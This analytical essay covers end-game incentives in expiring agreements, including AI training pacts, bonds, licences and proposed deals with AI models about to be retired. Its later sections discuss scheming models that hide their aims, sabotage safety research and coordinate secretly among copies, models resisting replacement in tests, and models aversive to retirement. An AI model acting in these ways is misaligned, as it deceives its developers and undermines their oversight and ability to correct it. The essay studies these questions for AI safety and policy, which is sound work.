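Koremenos's theory gives another reason to doubt the draft. She found that states usually want a finite term when conditions are as unpredictable as the coffee market, and AI is at least that unpredictable. For flexibility, the draft would instead let a technical body change the thresholds and definitions, subject to the Council's veto, and have all members meet every three years to review the agreement. But a state that came to find the terms unfair could not simply wait for them to end. Fearon's argument suggests that governments would therefore fight hard over every clause before signing. Scher and colleagues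 acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

Finke instead proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would draw up conditions for loosening the limits on training. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could also withdraw early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and members would need time to respond if an outsider started building one. This notice period is shorter than most of those in a sample of 86 international agreements.

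Four months' notice would also give the other members much less warning than the year in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and Finke doesn't require a departing state to give up its chips. A state could build up its permitted computing power, give notice, and start a large training run four months later.

The main risk of a fixed term, as Finke recognizes, is that developers who expect no renewal will spend the last part of it preparing to expand. Navies did this in the 1930s. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of battleships, and Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave when the treaty's minimum term ended two years later. Earlier that year, its navy had begun to design the Yamato class, which was far above the limit. It started building the first ship in November 1937, ten months after it was free to do so. A pact could also try to ban preparations, but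 Finke points out that this would make it harder to enforce.

Finke's plan also favors any state that wants the limits to end, because that state only has to reject every proposed condition for five years and then refuse the extension. The coffee exporters kept finding new terms as long as enough of them preferred some quotas to none. But in the fifth year of an AI agreement, a state that believed it was ahead might prefer no limits at all.

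## Keeping something at stake after the last day

The prospect of renewal can't restrain a party that no longer wants to renew, such as a state that expects to win once the limits lapse. That party may still comply in the final month if a violation would make it lose something later. Employers and treaty drafters have long arranged this, mostly through some form of deposit.

### How large a bond has to be

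A *bond* is money or another asset that a party hands over in advance and loses if someone proves that it breached the agreement. Each developer in the twelve-month pact could post a bond of D points with a neutral holder. Until now, each has seen the other's choice at the end of the month. Here, a breach stays hidden unless inspectors find it, which they do with probability q.

In month 12, a developer that keeps the pact gets 3 points and later recovers its bond, D. A developer that breaches gets 5 points but loses the bond with probability q, so it ends up with 5 − qD on average. Breaching is therefore no better than keeping the pact if the bond is at least 2/q.

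Inspectors can keep looking for breaches after the pact expires. If each month of inspection has a 10 percent chance of exposing a breach, the chance that it stays hidden for m months is 0.9ᵐ, so the chance of detecting it is q = 1 − 0.9ᵐ.

| Months of inspection after expiry | Chance of detection | Bond to deter one hidden month of breach | Bond to deter three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20 | 60 |
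| 6 | 47% | 4.3 | 12.8 |
| 12 | 72% | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| 24 | 92% | 2.2 | 6.5 |

Holding the bond for a year instead of a month cuts its required size by 86 percent. A second year reduces it only slightly more, because even certain detection would require a bond of 2. The last column covers a developer that cheats secretly from month 10 onwards. The developer gains 6 points but has only one bond to lose, so the bond has to be larger the longer a breach could stay hidden. These figures assume that a longer breach is no easier to find, which is probably too pessimistic.

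They also assume that the evidence lasts. If a developer may delete its records after six months, inspectors will find little after that, and the bond has to stay near 4.3 no matter how long it is held.

Inspectors can also make mistakes. If they have a 1 percent chance each month of wrongly condemning an honest developer, it has an 11 percent chance of losing its bond over a year. The bond deters cheating only to the extent that a cheat is more likely to lose it than an honest developer, so the twelve-month bond must rise to 3.3 points, and the honest developer loses nearly 0.4 points on average. With two years of inspection it would lose 0.6 points, so holding a bond for longer isn't always better.

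Bonds fail when the gain from a breach is too large. In the version of the pact where the gains grow every month, a breach in month 12 is worth 13 points, and the twelve-month bond is 18, half of what a developer earns from the pact in a year. If the breach brings a two-year lead that the other developer can't close, it is worth 98 points, and the bond is 137. Better inspection could lower the bond to 98 but no further, so a developer that can't post 98 points can't make its promise credible with a bond.

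Taking back what a developer gains from a breach would help somewhat. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete face-recognition models developed with users' photos. If a developer caught breaching the pact had to give up everything it gained by doing so, the 137-point bond would fall to 39. But that is still more than the 36 points the pact yields, and a developer with a decisive lead might refuse to delete anything.

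### Pay that arrives later

An employee about to retire has little to fear from dismissal. Becker and Stigler (1974) addressed this problem for officials who might take bribes. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, they proposed a pension that an official would forfeit if caught, and charging officials a fee on entry to recover its cost.

The pension has to satisfy the same formula as the bond. Lang (1987), in *Why Was There Mandatory Retirement?*, shows that the pension must be at least the value of cheating divided by the chance of being caught, plus interest for the wait. In his model, workers in effect receive interest on their bond while employed and get the bond back when they retire.

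In 1979 the economist Edward Lazear applied the idea to ordinary careers. A firm can pay workers less than they produce when they are young and more when they are old, so that anyone caught shirking loses the higher pay later. This makes older workers want to stay rather than retire, which Lazear thought could explain why firms set a mandatory retirement age. Balan, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, argues that firms made fewer of these deals after the law banned mandatory retirement. A fixed end date creates the need for deferred pay, but it can also make deferred pay affordable by limiting how long the firm pays the higher wages.

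Deferred wages are not a perfect substitute for a bond. *Do Deferred Wages Dominate Involuntary Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device?* (Akerlof and Katz, 1986) compares them to a trust fund that starts empty. New workers have almost nothing in the fund, so the threat of losing it doesn't stop them from shirking.

That weakness matters less in a pact between developers who can see each other's breaches. Early on, the threat of losing many months of cooperation deters each developer from breaching. That threat fades as the end date approaches, but by then the fund is at its largest. A developer that set aside a quarter of a point each month would have 3 points at the end of the year, enough to cover the twelve-month bond of 2.8. But if breaches can stay hidden, the early threat is weak as well, and the developers need a deposit from the start.

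Many workers couldn't borrow enough to post a deposit. Akerlof and Katz note that such payments were so rare that a newspaper reported in 1986 that the airline TWA was charging trainee flight attendants $250 to $1,000 for a course. A large AI developer could raise the money more easily than a start-up, so requiring the same bond from every company would favour the leading ones. An insurer could post the bond for a small company, but the company would then have less to lose unless the insurer could recover the money from it.

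The holder of the money may also cheat. If a developer sees a 20 percent chance that the holder will keep the bond whatever happens, only 80 percent of it works as a deterrent, and the twelve-month bond has to rise from 2.8 to 3.5. Akerlof and Katz think most firms care too much about their reputations to cheat. They cite a study in which 75 percent of pensioners received at least one pension increase between 1973 and 1979, although many of their former employers had no legal duty to pay it.

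Reputation is less reassuring when the party holding the money is a rival who may never need another deal. A neutral custodian avoids that problem, and would be just as useful for holding a payment promised to an AI system. There must also be enough money to pay what was promised. Johnsen and Marcus (2020), in *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct*, apply the theory to police officers, but they describe state and municipal pension systems as "frighteningly underfunded". An officer who doubts that the pension will be paid has less reason to avoid misconduct that could forfeit it.

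### What courts will enforce after a contract ends

In *Litton Financial Printing v. NLRB* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that contractual duties ordinarily end with the contract. A company had laid off ten workers almost a year after its agreement with their union expired, and the court refused to let the union use the agreement's arbitration procedure. It allowed exceptions for disputes about events before expiry, for rights that had already accrued, and for terms that the parties meant to survive. A contract can make that intention clear with a survival clause, which specifies the duties that outlast it.

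Payments that one side holds back until the other has performed raise a different legal question. The formula for a bond can require a sum far larger than the gain from a breach or the harm it does. For example, when inspection lasts a month, deterring a gain of 2 points takes a bond of 20. English courts won't enforce a sum that falls due on breach if it is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in performance.

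The UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015) shows how a contract can comply with that rule. Makdessi sold a controlling stake in a Middle Eastern advertising group and agreed not to compete with it. If he broke that promise, he would lose the last two instalments of the price. The court upheld the clause because it regarded the instalments as something the sellers earned partly by keeping their promises. The law firm Gowling WLG warns that the case doesn't make every eight-year restriction, or every loss of more than $100 million, enforceable.

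Developers whose pact is under English law should therefore consider structuring the deposit as a payment that each developer earns by complying, such as a share of a joint fund, due a year after the pact expires. Inspecting for longer would also help legally, because it brings the amount at stake closer to the gain from a breach.

A breach discovered years later may fall outside the time limit for suing. In *Canada Square Operations v Potter* (2023), also an English case, a borrower's loan had ended in 2010. In 2018 she learned that more than 95 percent of what she had paid for insurance on the loan was commission, and she sued. The ordinary time limit had passed, but the UK Supreme Court allowed her claim because the lender had deliberately concealed the commission. If English law governed a pact, a developer that hid a training run might likewise face a claim long after the pact ended.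 It would be safer for the pact itself to say that the time limit starts when the other side discovers the breach.

Courts can also police how a party behaves while it decides whether to continue. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Bhasin v. Hrynew* (2014), Can-Am sold savings plans through dealers, including Harish Bhasin. His contract renewed automatically unless one side gave six months' notice. Can-Am wanted a competing dealer, Hrynew, to audit Bhasin's records, and it misled Bhasin about Hrynew's role and about its plans to reorganize its dealers. When Bhasin refused the audit, Can-Am gave notice that it would not renew. The court held that Can-Am had breached a duty to perform the contract honestly. The law firm McMillan explains that this was because Can-Am's dishonesty was directly connected with its use of the non-renewal clause.

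The Canadian duty forbids lying but doesn't require a party to renew or to reveal its plans. A developer that promised its partner a renewal while secretly preparing to race could be liable, but one that prepared without saying anything probably would not be. English law has no general duty of good faith in contracts.

### Twenty years of the Energy Charter Treaty

Investment treaties use survival clauses because investors can't move a power plant or an oil field out of the country when the treaty ends. The first bilateral investment treaty, between Germany and Pakistan in 1959, protected existing investments for ten years after it ended. The Energy Charter Treaty's initial draft had no such clause. Kouroutakis recounts that the United States and the European Communities suggested protecting existing investments for twenty years after a state leaves, and that other delegations supported them.

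Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty in 2016, but the next year a British oil company and its subsidiaries brought a claim over restrictions on offshore drilling. In *Rockhopper Italia S.p.A., Rockhopper Mediterranean Ltd, and Rockhopper Exploration Plc v. Italy*, a tribunal ruled in 2022 that Italy had unlawfully expropriated their investment. A review committee annulled the award in June 2025 because the tribunal had not been properly constituted. The company has since begun a new arbitration, according to IISD's *Rockhopper Launches New ICSID Arbitration After Award Annulment* (2026). Italy will remain exposed to claims like this until 2036.

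Parties that regret a survival clause can try to cancel it together. The European Parliament and Council's *Decision (EU) 2025/1904* (2025) approved an agreement in which the EU and 26 of its members declare that the twenty-year clause never applied to claims by an investor from one EU country against another. Aceris Law's *What Options Remain for Investor-State Arbitration Under the ECT?* (2026) found no sign by March 2026 that the agreement had come into force. It is also unclear whether tribunals will follow it. D'Souza's *ECT Fallout* (2026) reports that most tribunals outside the EU's legal order have continued to hear such claims, though two declined to in October 2024.

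Investors can't veto an agreement between two states to end a treaty, because they are not parties to the treaty. UNCTAD's *International Investment Policymaking in Transition* calls it an open question whether survival clauses apply at all in that case. An AI pact could have the same weakness. If both developers cheated in month 12, both would be glad to cancel the inspections due to follow. To prevent this, the pact could give a regulator or another outsider the right to insist on the inspections.

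A survival period can also give the parties time to negotiate. Indonesia ended its investment treaty with Singapore in 2016, which started a ten-year survival period, and the two countries signed a new treaty in 2018. Wu (2024) studied 473 investment treaties in *Strategized Exit* and argues that some governments leave to gain leverage for a new deal. Leaving is less drastic than it looks because the survival clause keeps protecting existing investors.

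Twenty years is too long for most duties in an AI pact, since the models it covers may be obsolete in two. The pact should extend the power to discover and punish earlier breaches rather than the limit on training itself. If that limit continued for six months, month 18 would become the last round and the end-game problem would move there. A developer might still refuse the final inspection, so the custodian should return the bond only once the inspectors have finished.

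### After a deployment licence expires

A licence to offer an AI model to the public would need similar terms. A regulator might grant one for a year to a developer that doesn't plan to apply for another because it has a better model coming. When the licence expires, the developer must stop offering the old model, but it still has the weights and records, and some harm from the past year may not have come to light.

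| Duty that should outlast the licence | Until when | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | A year or more after the last known use of the model | The regulator |
| Keeping logs and test results | The end of inspections and of the time for bringing claims | The regulator, or a court hearing a claim |
| Guarding the weights | The developer destroys every copy or gets a new licence | The regulator, through inspectors |
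| Paying for harm | The ordinary legal time limit, or later if the developer hid the facts | Injured people, through the courts |

The duty to report incidents is the easiest to neglect, because a developer that has moved on to its next model gains nothing by investigating the old one and may fear losing its bond if it reports a problem. The licence should therefore require the developer to forfeit the bond only for breaking the rules or concealing an incident. Honestly reporting an accident should carry no penalty by itself. Business customers who ran the model on their own computers should also have to report incidents, since they may see failures that the developer can't.

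Proving a breach depends on logs. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market, but logs for as little as six months. Deleting logs that early would require a larger bond, because a breach would be harder to prove. Keeping them longer puts privacy at risk, because logs can include what users typed. An independent custodian could encrypt the sensitive parts and release them only for an investigation.

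The weights are harder to handle because they are both evidence and a hazard. Investigators may need the exact model to reproduce a failure, but thieves can steal any remaining copy. One sealed copy, controlled jointly by the developer and the regulator, would serve most investigations, and the developer could delete the rest. Inspectors can't easily confirm the deletion, which is a good reason for the duty to guard the weights to last as long as any copy does.

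A developer could also publish the weights on the licence's last day, and no later order would get them back. A bond might deter this if publication were worth little to the developer, but the harm could be many times larger than the bond. The licence should require separate permission to publish, and inspectors should watch for preparations to publish before the licence ends.

Liability to the public needs the least new law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software that goes on the market after 9 December 2026, and generally lets people claim for up to ten years after its release, whether or not a licence is still in force. Injured people have a strong reason to sue, but they must trace the harm to the model, which again depends on the logs. They also need a defendant with money, so the licence could require insurance that covers claims made after it expires.

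The regulator's powers also have to outlast the arrangement. If its authority covers only current licensees, a company could escape them by letting its licence lapse. If the statute granting that authority expires, as Utah's is due to, there may be nobody left to inspect the logs or claim the bond. The law should preserve these powers over former licensees and name a successor, such as the state's attorney general, in case the regulator closes.

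## Agreements with AI systems that will be replaced

A regulator can still pursue a developer after the developer's licence lapses. If a developer breaks a promise to an AI model it has since retired, the model isn't running, and it couldn't sue even if it were, because it isn't a legal person. Some researchers nevertheless want developers to make agreements with their models, including models that may be secretly working against the developers.

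### Paying a model to confess

Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris set out the main proposal in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025). A *schemer* is a model that hides its own aims and behaves well mainly to keep its developer's trust. Monitoring may not expose a schemer, so the developer could offer to pay it to reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research, report security flaws or explain the signals its copies use to coordinate in secret.

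The money would go to a foundation that serves the model's interests. Once the developer had partly checked the model's conduct, the model could spend some of the money on anything harmless, such as a cause it favours or computing time to work out what it values. Most of the money would stay invested until society was stable and investigators had better tools to check whether the model had kept the agreement.

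A schemer might accept a deal with humans because its other prospects are poor. Stastny and colleagues consider a model that has at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control over the future and will soon be obsolete. To have any influence after that, it needs a successor that gains power and wants to help it. The successor may have quite different aims, and secretly tampering with its training would be difficult. The successor also has no clear reason to reward a predecessor it never bargained with. Humans, unlike the successor, already exist and can make the model an offer now.

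Suppose, with invented numbers, that the early model has a 1 percent chance of taking control, a later model has a 40 percent chance, and humans keep control otherwise. If the early model confesses, it gives up its own chance and the later model's chance falls to 20 percent. In return, humans promise it a share of the resources they end up controlling. Humans could instead wait and offer the later model resources to stand down. The example assumes that everyone values resources in proportion to their amount.

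| Chance of payment, in the model's view | Smallest share the early model accepts | Smallest share the later model accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25% | 40% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 80% |
| 10% | 12.5% | No share is enough |
| *Most that humans would offer* | *26%* | *40%* |

The early model's help raises the chance of human control from 59 to 80 percent, so humans could give it about a quarter of everything and still be better off. A deal is possible even if the model thinks humans will probably break it. A deal with the later model would require it to trust humans completely, and even then neither side would gain.

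The early model's bargaining position therefore weakens with time, because its confession is most useful while the developer can still change how it trains or deploys the successor. A retired model might still have information to offer, such as a list of the times its copies sabotaged research, but that information would matter less. If capabilities jump quickly, the period for bargaining could be very short, because one model may be weak enough for ordinary controls and the next too strong for a deal to win its cooperation.

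### Two reasons to cheat

A model that agreed to a deal in March because it had no better option may have a better option by September. It might find a security hole, or learn that its successor shares its aims. Suppose humans offer the early model 10 percent of all resources. The model sees a 50 percent chance that they will honor the deal, and a 20 percent chance that a later model takes over and leaves it with nothing. It then expects to get 4 percent of all resources from the deal, and will keep the deal until it sees a better than 4 percent chance of getting everything some other way.

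A model paid monthly would have little to lose in its last month. Stastny and colleagues would instead give it "equity in a future where humans are in control". If the model helps a hostile successor in its final week, it reduces the chance that anyone will be around to pay it. Like a pension that it could forfeit, the equity gives the model as much to lose on its last day as on its first. But deferred pay won't restrain a model that cares only about the near future.

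Once the model has confessed, the developer is tempted to break the agreement, because it already has the information and may still control the money. It can also retrain the model, which by default won't remember the negotiation.

A developer might keep its agreement with a model it has replaced so that later models will trust it. As in the chain-store game, that trust could unravel if everyone knew which model would be the last whose help mattered. This is less likely because nobody knows which model that will be. But a developer that thought it had solved alignment might decide that it no longer needed a good reputation among models.

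### Who should hold the claim

Stastny and colleagues propose that the foundation's trustees represent the model, so that the model has to trust the trustees more than it trusts the developer. Because the law wasn't designed for such a duty, they would also choose trustees who care about the task. This arrangement would stop a developer from keeping the money only if the developer handed it over before the model confessed.

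Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, relies on individual people. The scheme, which came out of a discussion with the law professor Gabriel Weil, has several steps:

1. The model names people whom it expects to keep a promise.
2. The company signs a contract with each of them. It will pay if the model is safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and would spend the money acceptably.
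3. Each person agrees to recommend publicly that the model cooperate, because the contract has to impose obligations on both sides.
4. Each person also promises the model to spend the money as it asks. No court would enforce this promise.

If the company refuses to pay, these people can sue it and spend any settlement as the model wishes. The model has to trust them and the courts' willingness to enforce a contract between humans, but not the company. Choosing several people reduces the risk that the model gets nothing. If each of ten people has an independent 80 percent chance of keeping their word, the expected payout is still 80 percent of the money, but the model is almost certain to get some.

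Commenters on Nardo's post pointed out that these people might keep the money or settle quietly with the company. One suggested an escrow agent, who would hold the payment until the others confirmed that the model had complied. Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer, suggested trustees who would lose their own assets if they betrayed either side. Josh Snider objected that an AI takeover could happen before a court settled the dispute.

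A term of 2026 to 2028 is also long compared with a model's time in service. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, a year after its release, according to *Model deprecations*, the company's schedule for customers. At that rate, a three-year agreement would need the consent of about three models, which might each have different aims. It would be simpler to end each model's duties when its work ends and keep the humans' duty to pay in force afterwards.

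### Rights and repeated trade

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, would let AI systems hold claims themselves. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they argue that humans and capable AI systems are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each has reason to disempower the other first. A single promise not to attack would be hard to enforce. But if AI systems could own property and make contracts, the two sides could make many small trades, and whichever side attacked would lose all the later ones. Salib told Transformer for its article *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026) that without cooperative options, "it just leaves the uncooperative one".

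Small trades limit how much either side can gain by cheating once, but a model that expects to be retired next month has few future trades to lose if it cheats. Property would give it something to lose even after retirement, if the law still protected its savings and a preserved copy, or someone acting for it, could spend them.

Nardo doubts that legal rights for AI are desirable, or that courts will have tested them before they are needed. A model might also suspect that human judges would side with humans. One commenter worried that a model with rights over itself could refuse retraining, one of developers' main safety tools. Granting only property and contract rights might avoid this. Hernandez noted that the law already gives limited roles to things that aren't people, such as ships, which a court can seize to satisfy a claim.

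### Making the offer believable

An agreement won't help if the model thinks the offer is a test. Developers often test models in invented situations, and a fake offer of payment would be an obvious way to catch a model that is scheming. Lukas Finnveden suggests three remedies in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025).

The first is a rule against deceiving models about deals. It would cover offers of payment, requests for consent and statements that another copy of the model has already agreed to something. Developers could still use false scenarios elsewhere, including fake chances to seize power.

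The second is an "honesty string", a fixed sequence of characters that a developer includes only when everything it is telling the model is true. The model would learn about the string in training, and the developer would filter it out of messages from outside users. The string would be worthless if staff misused it even once and later models found out.

Finnveden's third remedy is compensation. If a model does something that it reasonably believes will help humans but go against its own interests, the developer later tries to compensate it enough that it doesn't regret helping. This would apply even when the model had no chance to negotiate, or when the developer had deceived it. The developer would need to save the model's weights, and ideally its conversations, so that investigators could work out years later what it was owed.

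If compensation is based on what a model gives up by helping, a model that wanted to take over receives more than one with modest aims. Agreeing on the amount in advance avoids part of this problem, but the model has to reveal itself to negotiate. Basing compensation on results removes the need to know what the model wanted, but someone has to estimate what would have happened without its help.

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training models to prefer, for example, a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. This could make bargaining possible even with a fairly powerful model. Suppose the later model in the earlier example valued resources at the square root of their amount. It would stand down for a guaranteed 16 percent, and a deal would be possible if it estimated the chance of payment to be at least 63 percent. But the developer would have to instil risk aversion in a model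 after failing to give it the intended aims.

### Deals that finish quickly

The easiest way to deal with a promise that may not last is to rely on it for less time. How much a developer can shorten that time depends on what it wants from the agreement.

| What the developer buys | When it can check | How many copies must cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of misalignment | Usually at once | One, in one conversation |
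| Honest work | At once for some tasks, years later for others | Often many |
| No attempt to take over | Mostly in retrospect | Nearly all |

A developer can buy evidence from a model and complete the exchange in a day. For example, it might agree to make a donation in return for an innocent-looking prompt that makes other copies of the model misbehave, then test the prompt and donate that same day. Neither side has to rely on what the other will do next year. A promise not to take over can't be settled this quickly, and neither can a deal for research that takes years to check.

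Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic offered Claude 3 Opus a small deal. According to Transformer, the model could object to a task it disliked instead of misleading the researchers, and in some versions objecting also earned up to $4,000 for causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But offering money had no more effect than offering to take the objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. Claude may have cared more about having its objection heard, or it may not have believed the offer of money.

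Small payments appeal most to models that want something soon, but the more worrying models want lasting influence. Keeping small promises still gives later models a record by which to judge developers. Developers have good reason not to make large payments early, because a hostile model could use the money to gain power. Nardo would not give models control of large resources until civilization was very secure, but would happily give $100 to a malaria charity at Claude's request.

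The proposals deal with different parts of the problem, so a developer would probably need several of them.

| Proposal | How it helps against non-payment | How it keeps the model honest |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation with trustees | Takes the money out of the developer's hands | Lets payment wait for an investigation |
| Human claimants | Gives someone the right to sue | Makes payment depend on conduct during the term |
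| Honesty rules and compensation | Make a real offer easier to recognize | Reward help even without a negotiation |
| Property and contract rights | Let the model own what it earns | Give it future trade to lose |
| Small, quick deals | Leave little time to go back on a promise | Buy only what the developer can check |

### What Anthropic has promised its retired models

Anthropic has made public promises about retiring its models without asking the models for anything in return. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models, and of models it puts to significant internal use from then on, "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the promise as going beyond anything he had seen at other labs.

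One of Anthropic's reasons for keeping model weights was safety, since some of its models had behaved badly in tests to avoid replacement. Keeping the weights makes retirement reversible, which might weaken the incentive to avoid it. But storage would do little for a model whose goal is to finish a task now.

Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences about future models, but it said, "we do not commit to taking action on the basis of such preferences." In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement. It asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic wrote a standard procedure and published a support page.

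Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic kept the model available to paying users and, on request, to developers. Opus 3 had asked for somewhere to share its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter for weekly essays "for at least the next three months". Staff would review the essays but not edit them. Anthropic did not promise other models the same treatment.

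The promise to keep model weights has lasted so far. Anthropic repeated it in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, according to The Decoder, and still cited it in its retirement schedule in late November.

Under the schedule, Anthropic sets an earliest retirement date for each new model and gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring one. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, will not retire before 9 November 2027. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire 60 days later, on 22 January 2027. Models can stay in service past their earliest retirement date, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was still active more than a month after its own. A model that can read the web can therefore look up roughly when it will be retired and, in its last two months, the exact date.

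The promise to keep weights depends on Anthropic's survival. If the company failed, its creditors or a buyer might have no duty to keep the files, and nobody has a clear right to object on a model's behalf. Depositing copies with a custodian would help, though each extra copy would also need protection from theft. Because Anthropic keeps the weights however a model behaves, the promise gives a scheming model no particular reason to confess. It would mainly help a future deal by keeping the model available to investigate and compensate.

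Some critics want developers to change how they retire models. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Starlight (2026) writes on behalf of the research group Anima Labs that older Claude models are strongly averse to retirement and newer ones much less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. Anthropic says it tries to train models to relate to retirement more positively, and this training could produce the same change in their answers. Interviews alone can't show whether a model minds retirement less or has only learned to say that it does.

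### What models want, and which model agrees

It isn't clear whether models want anything a developer can offer. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, told Transformer that models need only act as though they can make deals, whether or not they have inner experiences. On this view, an offer works if it changes the model's behavior and the model responds to whether humans keep their word. Developers can test this, but a model trained to please may accept an offer because the researchers seem to want it to.

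A model that isn't a schemer may also claim to be one, because it has read about payments for schemers or has slipped into playing the part. One comment on *Making deals with early schemers* suggested paying something for an admission and more for convincing evidence. But a model offered $5,000 for each proof of past scheming could scheme in order to collect. A developer could pay only for scheming that took place before the offer, but later models would then have less reason to come forward.

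Agreement in one conversation may not bind the model in others. Thousands of copies can run at once, and most would have no information about the deal. Stastny and colleagues suggest putting a model-written summary into later prompts, or training the model on documents about the negotiation. They think training would probably work best. Training could give every copy this information without making them all inclined to keep the deal. A model may pursue different aims in different settings, and further training could change those aims before the term ends. This is a serious problem if the developer wants a year of restraint from the model, but a minor one if it only wants a single piece of evidence.

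A company can promise money, computing time and the preservation of weights, but it has no authority to promise a share of humanity's future or rights that only a legislature can grant. A government might also cancel what the company did promise. In a comment on Nardo's post, Stephen Fowler suspected that no major government would accept private bargaining with AI systems. He also feared that researchers who felt bound by such promises would be easier to manipulate or blackmail. Involving governments would answer part of this objection, but it could take longer than the short period in which an early model is worth paying.

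Salib raised a different doubt, telling Transformer that even a deal that goes to plan could leave the model worse off, because its developer may respond to the confession by changing the model or withholding it from use. The payment has to make up for that as well as for any chance of taking power that the model gives up.

### How long a promise to a model should bind

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) examines whether people should make binding agreements before advanced AI transforms the world, while its effects are still poorly understood, or wait until they are wiser. The paper's objection to waiting is that some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will end up with the advantage.

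In the essay's main example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have equal chances of winning a decisive advantage. The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser would keep 1. If each side values resources by order of magnitude, it would value this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, but an even split would give it 5,000. Once one side knows it will win, it has little reason to share. The same applies to a model and its developer, so the best time for them to agree is before either is confident of getting its way.

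People may give away too much in an agreement and later see that they reasoned badly. An expiry date limits the damage, but the essay warns that the stronger side would get better terms at the renegotiation, and that both sides might race to become stronger before then. A model awaiting replacement would almost certainly do badly in a renegotiation, because it would probably have nothing left to offer by then.

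The essay also considers letting an impartial judge, perhaps a future AI system, cancel deals that were clearly unwise when made. That would reassure humans, but a model would see it as another way for them to avoid paying. A limit on how much anyone can promise is easier to trust, because the model knows the limit before it confesses. Money already in the foundation's account is even safer. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* notes that courts in most common-law countries generally won't enforce a transfer of income expected from a contract that doesn't yet exist, so a company's pledge of future wealth might be worth little even to a human claimant.

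## How renewal should work

Two companies, two states, or a regulator and a licensee can usually make another agreement when the current one expires, and that chance can be worth more to each of them than what they would gain from a breach in the last month. A model about to be retired will probably never make another agreement with its developer.

### What a chance of renewal is worth

Suppose the developers in the twelve-month pact can renew it for another twelve months each time it ends. If neither has breached it, they renew with probability r. If either has, or if renewal fails for some other reason, both breach every month from then on.

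A renewed term gives each developer 3 points a month instead of 1, which is 24 extra points over the year. The chance of at least one more term is r, the chance of at least two is r², and so on, so the expected number of further terms is r + r² + r³ + … = r/(1 − r). The prospect of renewal is therefore worth 24r/(1 − r) points to each developer.

A developer that breaches in month 12 gains 2 points but forfeits the prospect of renewal, which is worth 24r/(1 − r) points, where r is the chance of renewal. Breaching brings no net gain if 2 ≤ 24r/(1 − r), which holds when r is at least 1/13, or about 8 percent.

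Now suppose one breach is worth 240 points, perhaps because it brings a lasting lead. The same steps give 240 − 240r ≤ 24r, so r must be at least 240/264, or 10/11. The developers would have to expect the pact to last ten more years on average. With a gain this large, the end date hardly matters, because the chance of renewal would have to be about 90 percent even in month 1.

| Gain from a breach in month 12 | Chance of renewal needed if every breach comes to light in time | Chance needed if half do |
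|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 14% |
| 13 | 35% | 52% |
| 24 | 50% | 67% |
| 120 | 83% | 91% |
| 240 | 91% | 95% |

The figures in the middle column apply when the parties learn of every breach before they decide on renewal. If they learn of only half the breaches by then, a party loses half as much on average by breaching, and the chance of renewal has to be higher.

The calculation also assumes that nobody knows which term will be the last, which isn't true when renewals are capped. Utah's mitigation agreements allow one extension, as did New START, so in the extended term r is zero and the parties again know when the game will end. The formula also counts points in later years as fully as points now, which gives later years too much weight for an industry where few people plan ten years ahead.

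The prospect of renewal deters a breach only to the extent that a breach makes renewal less likely. Suppose the parties renew 90 percent of the time after good conduct. If a breach always ended the pact, the breaching party would lose 216 points. If the parties still renewed 60 percent of the time after a breach, because both wanted the next term anyway, the loss would be only 72. The closing vote discussed earlier has this weakness, which is a reason to let someone other than the parties decide whether a breach rules out renewal.

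### Who has to act, and when

Drafters can change the chance of renewal, and the moment at which the parties learn that a term is the last.

| Design | When the parties learn that the end is coming | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative renewal | When someone refuses to sign, or the date passes | Ends through inattention as well as by choice |
| Automatic renewal | When someone objects | Can carry a bad arrangement forward unread |
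| Early renewal | Months before the end, if the answer is no | The months after a refusal |
| Rolling term with notice | When someone gives notice | The notice period |
| Staggered expiry | Separately for each duty | The last duty to expire |
| Hidden or random end | Only when it ends | Nobody can plan for it |

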